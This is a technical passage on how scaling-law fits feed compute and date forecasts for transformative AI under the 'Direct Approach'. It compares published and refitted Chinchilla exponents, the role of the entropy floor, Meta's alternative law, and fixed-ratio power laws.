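The last step is to find the compute needed for the target length. For a paper of 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 53, the KL divergence has to fall to about 0.017 nats. Under the published coefficients, this takes about 10³¹ operations if compute is split optimally between model size and data. Barnett's companion post, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, gives a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, which includes this figure. Barnett also says in the post that the framework will most likely be useless for forecasting.

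The exponents strongly affect this result. Under the published law, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.155, so ten times as much convincing text takes about 3 million times the compute. Epoch AI's refit to 240 Chinchilla runs changes the exponent to −0.178, which lowers the requirement for a paper to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, one-seventieth of the earlier figure. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) reran the forecast's code with the refitted coefficients and found earlier dates for transformative AI. The dates were much earlier still with the fit to all 245 runs, which includes five unusual runs and has an exponent of −0.196.

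E does not appear in the final calculation, but the method requires the fitted E to equal the true entropy of the text. If the true entropy were more than 0.017 nats below the fitted E, a model that followed the additive law would never meet the target at any size. E differs by 0.12 nats between the published fit and the refit, and by 0.61 nats between the two laws on SK-Grid. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of the forecast, uses a standard deviation of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for the exponents, but lists no uncertainty for E.

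Under Meta's law, the KL divergence would become u^k. With the SK-Grid coefficients, the same target takes about 5 × 10³⁰ operations under the additive law and about 5 × 10³⁸ under Meta's. These requirements differ by a factor of 100 million, although both formulas describe the same runs to within about 1%. Meta's law predicts a lower loss at these large budgets, but it also puts the floor much lower, so the loss must fall further to reach the target. Neither number is a usable forecast, since both extrapolate from runs of at most 10²¹ operations.

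Other guesses also change the forecast date. The interactive model combines the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its last version gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, an earlier version gave 2036. Between the two versions, Epoch AI changed its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress, among other things.

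If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, a single power law in compute may be enough for a forecast, without a floor or a formula that covers every N and D. On the highest-compute Farseer runs with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, separate power laws for each ratio had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Meta's law. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple used a similar approach to predict benchmark scores. At a fixed ratio, a power law in training compute described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, and it extrapolated better than a two-step method that predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy.
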